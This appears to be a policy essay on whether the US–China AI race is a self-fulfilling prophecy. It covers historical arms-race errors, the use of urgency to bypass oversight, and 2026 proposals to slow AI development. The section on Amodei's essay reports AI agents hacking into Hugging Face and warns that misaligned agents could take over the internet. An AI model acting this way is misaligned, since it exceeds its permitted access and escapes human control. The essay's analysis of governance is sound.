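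The evidence suggests that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, though not a secure one. Katzke and Futerman expect a victory to go badly for reasons that include war and loss of control, and all of these reasons reduce the value of racing alone. Racing alone also has less economic value because, according to an article in Lawfare, AI products have few of the network effects that would let the first company keep its market. America's chip sales to China also suggest a trust dilemma.

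But a government that expected to keep control of a superintelligence and use it to disarm its rivals would see great value in racing while those rivals held back. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" as a source of American leverage. The choice also depends on how leaders see the payoffs, so an administration that worries little about alignment may believe it is in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is not.

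Competition between AI companies looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that released better models while its competitors held back could take their customers. The investor Jaan Tallinn has said that leading companies are now asking for a slowdown, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Such requests fit either game, since joint restraint is better than a joint race in both. If a company stopped once it was confident that its competitors had stopped, that would suggest more strongly that it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that asks for a rule binding everyone, but keeps racing until the rule arrives, is acting like a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

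The critique therefore applies more strongly to what American politicians say about China than to what one American company says about another.

### The German atomic bomb

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) warns AI researchers by describing two cases in which brilliant people wrongly thought they were in a race. He relies mainly on the historian Richard Rhodes and on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans.

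In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt to urge work on an atomic bomb. They had reason to fear that Germany would build one first, since German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941, and its cost eventually reached 0.4% of America's annual output. But in June 1942 Hitler decided against a similar effort. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed its scarce workers and raw materials for other weapons. Belfield cites the historian Adam Tooze on these shortages.

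This was a mistaken race, but it fits Merton's pattern only loosely, because the American project was secret and American fears did not make Germany build a bomb. The race that followed was with the Soviet Union, which stole American research and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Belfield speculates that without the wartime project, nuclear weapons might have arrived perhaps a decade later, after Stalin's death, when countries might have found it easier to agree on controls.

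The project was not clearly a mistake when it began, either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) says scientists were "surely right" to support it in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. The game helps explain why. Suppose holding back while Hitler built a bomb was worth −10, not 0. Holding back is then worth 4p − 10(1 − p), which beats racing only if p is above 12/13, or about 92%. Even someone who thought Germany was probably not building a bomb had good reason to race. By the same reasoning, anyone who exaggerates how bad coming second would be can start a race without lying about the rival's plans.

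Continuing the Manhattan Project became harder to defend by late 1944, when it was evident that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign, and he kept his reasons to himself under threat of deportation. A reader of Belfield's essay concluded from this that people who have invested heavily in a race are much less likely to leave it, even when they learn that nobody is racing against them.

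### The missile gap

The other case is closer to Merton's pattern, because people on both sides talked openly. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. A month later the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". The US Air Force and the CIA (Central Intelligence Agency) expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages".

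In 1961 a new American intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles at four. The United States had about forty. By then the country had rushed to build missiles that could reach their targets in minutes, which left both countries' leaders little time to judge whether a warning of attack was real. Belfield estimates that the rush produced large missile forces about five years sooner than they would otherwise have appeared.

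The Soviet Union later built up its own forces, as a self-fulfilling prophecy would predict. But this order doesn't prove that American missiles caused the Soviet build-up, since the Soviet Union had tested the first such missile and might have wanted many more anyway. The truth didn't end the race either, as the United States did not slow down in 1961 or 1962. In October 1961 an American official said publicly that there was no gap. Belfield suggests that this speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, so even an accurate correction can provoke a rival.

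Readers of the essay objected that Belfield had the benefit of hindsight and had chosen two cases that suited the argument. American analysts also made the opposite mistake, for instance by expecting the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and did not try to show which error is more common. The cases therefore show that a false fear can speed up a dangerous technology, but not how often it does.

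AI may be more prone to such errors than missiles were, because software can't be photographed from the air. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on matching it. Belfield suggests watching for signs of a secret project, such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, or unusual use of computing power.

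In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period in which nobody knows what AI can do, and that faster development could therefore make relations between countries more stable. The missile gap supports her first claim, since the fear grew out of ignorance. It supports the second less, because better intelligence corrected the mistake, while building missiles faster only added to the danger.

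### How much can words do?

American officials and company leaders have talked about an AI race for years. If talk alone could easily provoke China into racing to superintelligence, China should be racing by now, but it does not appear to be. This is evidence against the strongest version of the critique, though not conclusive evidence, because the same speeches could alarm China's leaders once they think superintelligence is near.

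Investment may also matter more than words. AI companies need customers to pay for their huge spending on computing power and staff, and that pressure would remain if everyone stopped using the word "race". But the two causes are hard to separate, because companies raise the money partly by telling investors how large the prize is and how soon someone will win it. Some of the talk may also be aimed at regulators. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the race to resist rules. If so, such talk could weaken safety at home without affecting China.

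A warning can also change people's behaviour so much that what it predicts doesn't happen, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". Fear of nuclear war had some of this effect. According to Belfield, the founding books of arms control appeared in the early 1960s, and many members of the Harvard and MIT seminar behind them went into government and later contributed to the first American–Soviet agreement on nuclear arms, in 1972.

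Whether a warning starts a race or prevents one depends a good deal on what it warns about. A warning that a rival will win lowers trust, while a warning that whoever wins will lose control makes winning less attractive. Suppose the government that raced because its trust fell to 60% also became convinced that racing alone carried a 60% chance of disaster rather than 40%. Racing alone would then be worth only 2, and the government would hold back whenever its trust was above one half. With its trust at 60%, it would stop racing. If a joint race also looked more dangerous than before, the government would hold back with even less trust.

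Even a well-meant warning can encourage what it warns against, though. Another of Belfield's readers gave the example of Japan's biological weapons programme. It supposedly began because Westerners were writing about the dangers of such weapons and the need to ban them, and the Japanese assumed that Western countries had programmes of their own. AI researchers run a similar risk when they call for a treaty because superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, since a foreign government may believe the claim about power and ignore the call for a treaty.

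Warnings that affect whether a race happens also leave a misleading record. Critics can call a warning a false alarm if it prompts countries to cooperate and no race follows, while its author looks wise if the warning itself provokes a race.

Finally, a self-fulfilling claim may already have come true. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the story of an American–Chinese race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. If the race became real next year, showing that it began as a fiction would not give either government a reason to stop. Similarly, depositors who learned that the rumour behind a bank run had been false would still be right to withdraw their money once the bank was running out of cash.

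Merton doubted that education alone could break such a circle. Around the crash of 1929, an average of 2,276 American banks suspended operations each year. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28. The insurance guaranteed people's deposits, so they no longer lost money by staying calm when others panicked. For countries that fear a race, the nearest equivalent would be a reliable way to check that the other side is holding back.

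## Has urgency been used to avoid oversight and public consent?

Courts, legislatures and public consultations all take time, so anyone who wants to avoid them has a reason to claim that a decision can't wait. Many claims of urgency about AI have come from people with such a reason, including companies facing regulation and officials who would rather act without Congress. Their claims may still be true. It is easier to judge what each speaker asked for, and whether it would reduce the danger they described, than to judge whether they were sincere.

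In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the word "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. Someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that a threat could destroy something people value, often the state itself. An audience, such as a parliament or the voters, must accept this claim before the speaker can take steps that the audience would normally refuse, such as ruling by decree or keeping decisions secret.

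The theory isn't a way to judge whether a threat is real. A government can securitise a real danger or an imaginary one, and it can also handle a real one through ordinary politics, as most countries do with road deaths. Buzan and colleagues generally preferred ordinary politics because an emergency cuts debate short, but they accepted that a state facing invasion may have little choice.

Emergencies usually give governments more power over companies and citizens. With AI, officials and companies have often used one to argue for fewer rules.

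### Winning first and regulating later

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that rules should wait until the country has a secure lead, because each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than oversight could.

Abiri's evidence comes mostly from public statements. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Companies used similar language when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan that year. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. OpenAI warned that state rules could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment,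 but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model quickly.

Abiri finds a milder version in China. In 2023 the Chinese government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, but kept its security assessments and political controls on content. Abiri admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial, because its internal debates are secret.

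Statements like these can't show that the speakers were insincere, since someone who truly feared a Chinese victory would say much the same. Abiri therefore takes the security argument at face value and asks whether it works. It depends on three assumptions:

- A temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Rules slow companies down enough to affect who wins.
- Getting there first makes a country safer overall, even with less tested AI.

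Abiri cites a ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbots' answers as evidence against a lasting lead. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI as China and almost twelve times as much private investment, but ideas spread through published models and researchers who changed jobs.

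This objection is weaker if takeoff is fast, because even a lead of a few months could then be decisive. But a system that improves that quickly also needs more checking.

Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Some AI rules would certainly slow companies down, and supporters of a pause want them to. It is more doubtful that modest rules would slow companies down, since reporting accidents would probably take a company far less time than waiting for a licence.

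Abiri's most far-reaching claim is that deregulation makes countries less safe. In the near term, it leaves them more exposed to cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, unregulated models could help small groups make biological weapons, and companies racing towards AGI could deploy systems they can't control. Each country that deregulates out of fear adds to the dangers facing all the others. The argument is persuasive about the risks from a country's own models, including the risks to rivals that steal them, but less persuasive about foreign models, which domestic rules can't make safe.

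### Companies that promoted the race

*When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how technology companies promoted the story of an AI race with China. One of them summarised the findings for Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

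Other companies made similar warnings but wanted different things.

| Who | What they said about the rivalry | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | American firms would fall behind Chinese competitors | Fewer limits on technology such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI | The US had to dominate military AI before its adversaries did | More military spending on AI |
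| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | A California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead | The bill's defeat |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI had to prevail over China's | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits |
| Anthropic | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
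| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |

Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions from the same rivalry, and each conclusion suited the company's business. Nvidia sells the chips, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would like to buy them. Accepting that the rivalry matters does not settle whether a particular policy would help.

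Most people in this debate have a stake in it, and some who argue for urgency have profited directly. Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion. Transformer accepts that some advocates of urgency sincerely believe their case. It also discloses that its own main funder has close links to Anthropic and supported research groups that shaped the Biden administration's China policy.

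Senators have heard companies argue both that regulation would help China win and that it would make America more like China. Zuckerberg warned in 2018 that Chinese companies would benefit from a different set of rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies already serve the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying China's regulations.

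### The AI Action Plan and state laws

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan brought many of these requests together. It called for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster and having the government buy more AI, and it discouraged states from regulating the technology. A government can propose all of this through ordinary politics, but the plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

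The attempt to override state laws went further outside ordinary politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban never became law. In Buzan and colleagues' terms, the supporters had declared an emergency, and Congress, their audience, had not accepted the measure they wanted.

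In December, President Trump tried to achieve much the same result without Congress. National Law Review's *Trump's December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025) quotes his warning that America's lead "won't last long" if 50 states make their own rules. Days later he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

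Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override laws like Colorado's, and Butler's group disputed that too. By then Colorado had already weakened its law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it, and in May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Colorado may have had other reasons, but a legal threat can lead a state to change its law even if a court would have rejected the challenge.

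One respectable argument for a single national rulebook has nothing to do with China. A company that has to follow 50 sets of rules spends money on lawyers that it could spend on safety. Congress is now considering that argument through the ordinary legislative process. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reports. Because the draft is public, the House, which will have a Democratic majority from January, can debate and amend it.

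### A testing framework that outsiders can't read

The Trump administration has also used urgency to give itself more control over AI. In April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called an urgent meeting of Wall Street chief executives to warn them about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The White House then prepared an order on examining powerful models before release.

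On 21 May, hours before the ceremony, Trump called off the signing of an AI executive order. He said he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). But some of Nextgov/FCW's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several technology executives couldn't attend. Competition with China may therefore have been the reason for the delay or only a convenient explanation.

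Trump signed an order on 2 June. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, then design a framework under which developers could voluntarily submit their unreleased models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a clause saying that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without authority from Congress, and the order cited none.

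In practice the government had a good deal of power over releases. Reddy notes that within weeks it had shaped the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

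The White House announced that it had finished its AI framework by the deadline of 1 August. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. That month the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

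On 30 October the government refused to release the main documents, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists what it withheld:

- the framework itself, which is seven pages long
- a draft executive order that the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority
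- 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, identifying "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) is Protect Democracy's account of the case. Allen objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress. The government answers that disclosure could gravely damage national security. This is plausible for some of the material. Details of how the government tests AI models' hacking skills could help attackers, and a list of companies with early access could give them targets.

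It is much harder to see why the public can't know which law the government is relying on. According to Bot Mutiny, the government withheld the draft order under an exemption that protects internal deliberations and legal advice, and did not cite national security.

The administration has used competition with China to oppose public rules for AI companies, and the danger of cyberattacks to justify rules it won't publish. These policies have opposite effects on the companies, but both have moved decisions from legislatures to the president and his officials.

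### Acceleration and a share sale

Anthropic had a financial interest in the timing of evidence about its own acceleration. METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, and Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public on 18 November at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mentions the share sale right after noting that Anthropic had redacted METR's most useful evidence. Salvaggio doesn't openly accuse the company of timing the report for investors, but readers could easily infer it, since people would presumably pay more for a company whose product is learning to improve itself.

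Salvaggio's more substantial objection is that METR relies on computer-graded tests. Developers now train models on this kind of task, so higher scores may not mean better research judgement. This criticism is fair regardless of Anthropic's interest in selling shares.

The suspicion about timing is reasonable, but some facts weaken it. Salvaggio describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, but METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions. A company selling shares also has to tell buyers about serious risks, so some disclosure was to be expected then, whatever its motives. And Anthropic's public statement in August had been more modest than METR's estimate.

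A motive for making a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't prove it false. Readers can reasonably give less weight to evidence that relies on Anthropic's word, such as its staff's opinions of their own speed, and more to tests of released models, which outsiders can repeat. Independent checks would also help investors who want to know whether the acceleration is real.

### Urgency as a reason for oversight

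People who want more oversight also say that time is short. A September 2026 GovAI paper, for example, argues that governments should prepare for a possible intelligence explosion. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

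Warnings about a dangerous technology can help a company seem important to investors and governments, but in the lawsuit they become a liability if the judge takes them literally. A company that now called the danger remote would have to explain why its leaders had described it so differently.

Campaign groups have interests too, since alarm can bring them donations and attention. Claims that there is plenty of time can be just as convenient for those who make them. A company that opposes regulation benefits if a legislature spends another five years studying the subject. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", Transformer reports, while the administration he serves says it must hurry to beat China. These positions are compatible, because a country could race to sell AI without expecting AGI soon. But together they support moving fast while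 giving little attention to the dangers.

### Four tests for strategic use

Since sincerity is hard to judge, it makes more sense to examine the measure that someone wants. Four questions help:

- Does the measure fit the threat?
- Does the speaker accept limits too?
- Can outsiders check the evidence?
- Does the power expire?

The table applies them to the order against state laws, which would reduce oversight of AI companies, and to the federal testing framework, which increases it.

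| Test | Order against state laws | Federal testing framework |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the threat? | Poorly. Laws such as Colorado's mainly concern how firms use AI in decisions about people, which has little effect on who builds the strongest model | Fairly well. Testing a model's hacking skills before release could give defenders time to prepare |
| Speaker accepts limits? | Not consistently. The government has allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China | Barely. The order rules out mandatory licences, but officials influenced releases anyway |
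| Outsiders can check? | Partly. The order is public and courts can review its use, but the effect of state laws on America's lead is hard to measure | Hardly at all. The government has withheld the framework and the record on its legal basis |
| Power expires? | Only if a president or a court ends it | Unknown, because the text is secret |

Neither measure does well. The government could improve the framework considerably by publishing its legal basis and procedures, letting members of Congress inspect the secret parts, and setting an end date. Those changes would not help the order much, because its main weakness is how little it would do about the danger used to justify it.

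Asking when a measure expires is especially revealing when people say the window is short. The ban on state AI rules that the House passed in 2025 would have lasted until about 2035. For anyone who expected superintelligence within a few years, that was hardly temporary, because the ban would have covered the whole period in which the rules might have mattered. The three-year limit in the June 2026 draft is better, although even three years is too long on the shortest timelines.

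The lawsuit does better on most of these tests. The nonprofits are not asking for power over AI for themselves. A judge would hear evidence from both sides in public and could later lift any order. The lawsuit does worst on how well it fits the threat, because an order against five American companies would not stop foreign ones.

People who claim urgency in good faith can still fail a test such as whether they can make their evidence public. The American officials who began the atomic bomb project in 1942 could not have disclosed their evidence about Germany, but their fear was reasonable. Failing a test is therefore a reason to demand closer supervision, for instance by judges or legislators with security clearance, before accepting an exceptional measure.

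### What pace does the public want?

Most Americans have told pollsters they would accept slower AI progress, though leaders who remove rules to win a race often claim to act for the nation. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In another 2025 survey, by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proved safe and controllable. About 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

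The sponsors have very different aims. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, while the Special Competitive Studies Project is closely associated with the argument that America must compete with China. Since both found so little support for speed at any cost, slanted questions are a less likely explanation for either result.

These polls don't show how much delay people would accept, or whether they would accept it if China kept developing AI. People can also support safety rules without supporting a pause. Both surveys came before the mathematical breakthroughs and METR's report of 2026, which might have made people more cautious or more eager to stay ahead. In May 2026 Republicans were divided between backing the industry and siding with voters worried about jobs and electricity bills, according to Binkley and O'Brien.

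Polls make it hard for a government to assume that the public consents to going faster, though they can't establish how much time is left, and most people who answer them have no special knowledge of AI. If officials think the danger from China justifies a pace that most voters have said they don't want, they could make that case to Congress. Congress can now hold a hearing in less time than the White House has kept its framework secret.

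## Can the window be lengthened on purpose?

The shortest estimates of the critical window are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development. People who argue for haste usually treat the window's length as a fact about the technology, which they can estimate but not change. During 2026 researchers, campaigners and the head of a leading AI company all proposed ways to slow down, and the American president and the British prime minister have now responded.

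### Four proposals

In a paper GovAI published in September 2026, Alan Chan and his co-authors call for governments to supervise AI companies closely and limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. The co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. In January, Forethought published William MacAskill's proposal for a one-month pause and a global convention when an intelligence explosion is about to begin. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, sets out "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) calls for governments to ban superintelligence now and not wait for "another warning shot".

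| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would enforce it | What would trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's measures | The pace of capability growth, and unsafe AI research | Governments, with auditors inside the companies | Supervision starts now, with shutdowns and international pacing if needed |
| MacAskill's convention | All work on the most advanced AI, for a month | The United States, joined by any country that also pauses | A panel of experts decides that AI has crossed an agreed threshold |
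| Plan A | The use of better algorithms, but not the growth of computing power | The United States and China, each able to destroy the other's data centres | A deal between the two on the brink of an intelligence explosion |
| Miotti's ban | Superintelligence | Governments | Nothing further, since it would start now |

### Speed limits

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* records that Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues suggested a speed limit as early as 2023, in which developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability. Ord mentions a monthly limit and enforced pauses at set levels of capability as options.

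A legal limit on the pace of AI progress needs a reliable measure of that pace. Suppose a law allowed companies to improve their models at no more than 1.5 times the pace of 2024. METR's estimates of Anthropic's pace fall on both sides of that limit, so a court could hardly fine the company on that evidence. Capability also jumps when a company finishes training a model, so a monthly limit would have to apply to an average or to the size of each jump.

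Chan and co-authors would have companies report what regulators need to know, including how much of their research AI does, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. Auditors would work inside the companies. Automated research would run on secure computers cut off from outside networks, and someone would monitor the riskiest experiments and be able to shut them down. Governments can start on most of this without agreeing on a speed limit, and they would need much of it to enforce one.

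### Pausing at the brink

MacAskill wants the United States to commit in advance to a pause. A panel would watch AI benchmarks, investment and economic data, and declare when AI had crossed the threshold for pausing. American companies would then stop work on their most advanced systems for a month while delegates drafted treaties on further AI development, new weapons, space resources and protecting democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal models.

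A month is very little time for so many treaties, given that the EU's AI Act took more than three years. MacAskill expects countries to do much of the drafting beforehand, to have useful AI help by then, and to extend the pause if they need longer. The plan suits a takeoff that lasts months or a few years. If takeoff lasted only weeks, the delegates might arrive too late, unless the pause began automatically.

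Plan A would add ten years to the critical window. Companies could keep adding chips and studying new algorithms, but they would have to publish the algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Plan A restricts algorithms rather than chips because a very large model can write out its reasoning in words that people can read, while a smaller, more efficient one might reason in a form that nobody can follow. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, people would eventually close the window deliberately, by handing control to AI once they were certain that it was fully aligned.

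The AI Futures Project recommends this but does not predict that it will happen. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the proposal imagines an alarmed president quickly taking charge of the companies and binding the country for a decade. This is a serious weakness, because the United States would hold at least two presidential elections in that time, and each new president would have to want to continue the deal.

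### A ban that could end

Many supporters of a ban do not want it to be permanent. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by someone who signed a public statement against superintelligence, quotes the statement's two conditions for lifting a prohibition: broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told the Future of Life Institute that the proposal was a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

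A ban also has to define what it forbids. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft limits AI development directly. If a developer exceeded the limits without permission from an international authority, the treaty would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence.

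*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) describes how such a treaty could work. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of calculations a developer could use to train a model, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how they were being used. The agreement would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think this would be enough if countries adopted it today, but admit that the political will is missing and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Better algorithms, for instance, would let a secret project do more with fewer chips, so the longer governments wait, the less a limit on computing power will achieve.

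### The politics of 2026

In May, Trump said that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*). By the autumn he was much less willing to consider a slowdown, although AI companies had begun to ask for one.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree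 on safety standards and speed limits, and that their governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators.

NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk said they shared Amodei's concerns. Altman added that OpenAI would not go public before 2027 because of safety concerns, and that its officials had discussed pausing tests. Trump replied the next day that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. He wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI, wins", though he conceded that "we can put guardrails". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the US lose the race to China.

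Trump's adviser David Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is a fair challenge to any one company, and METR's assessment, which ran until late October, gave no sign that Anthropic had slowed down on its own. The challenge works less well for companies acting together. Amodei said some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

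In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the company winning it set everyone's pace. The White House soon gave the companies a large say. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

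Days later, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The refusal was not total, since the White House had just taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed those steps in a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to superintelligence itself while promoting safety.

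The British government took the danger more seriously than Trump had. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could build itself without human control. Burnham will use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

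- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers report risks and incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these guardrails limits speed, though the first could justify a limit. The UK AI Security Institute, which briefed Burnham, said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If a compact applied the first guardrail literally, a developer that couldn't show that people would stay in control of its next model would not be allowed to build it. But even a quick agreement in 2027 might come too late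 if the AI Futures Project is right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive that year.

### Rivals outside an agreement

Johnson's objection, that China would overtake a country that slowed down, is stronger against some proposals than others. MacAskill's pause would set the US back one month. If Asia Society is right that the American lead is two to three months, the US would lose a third to a half of it, which is serious but not disastrous. A one-sided halt of two years would last many times longer than that lead and erase it if China carried on, although China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence.

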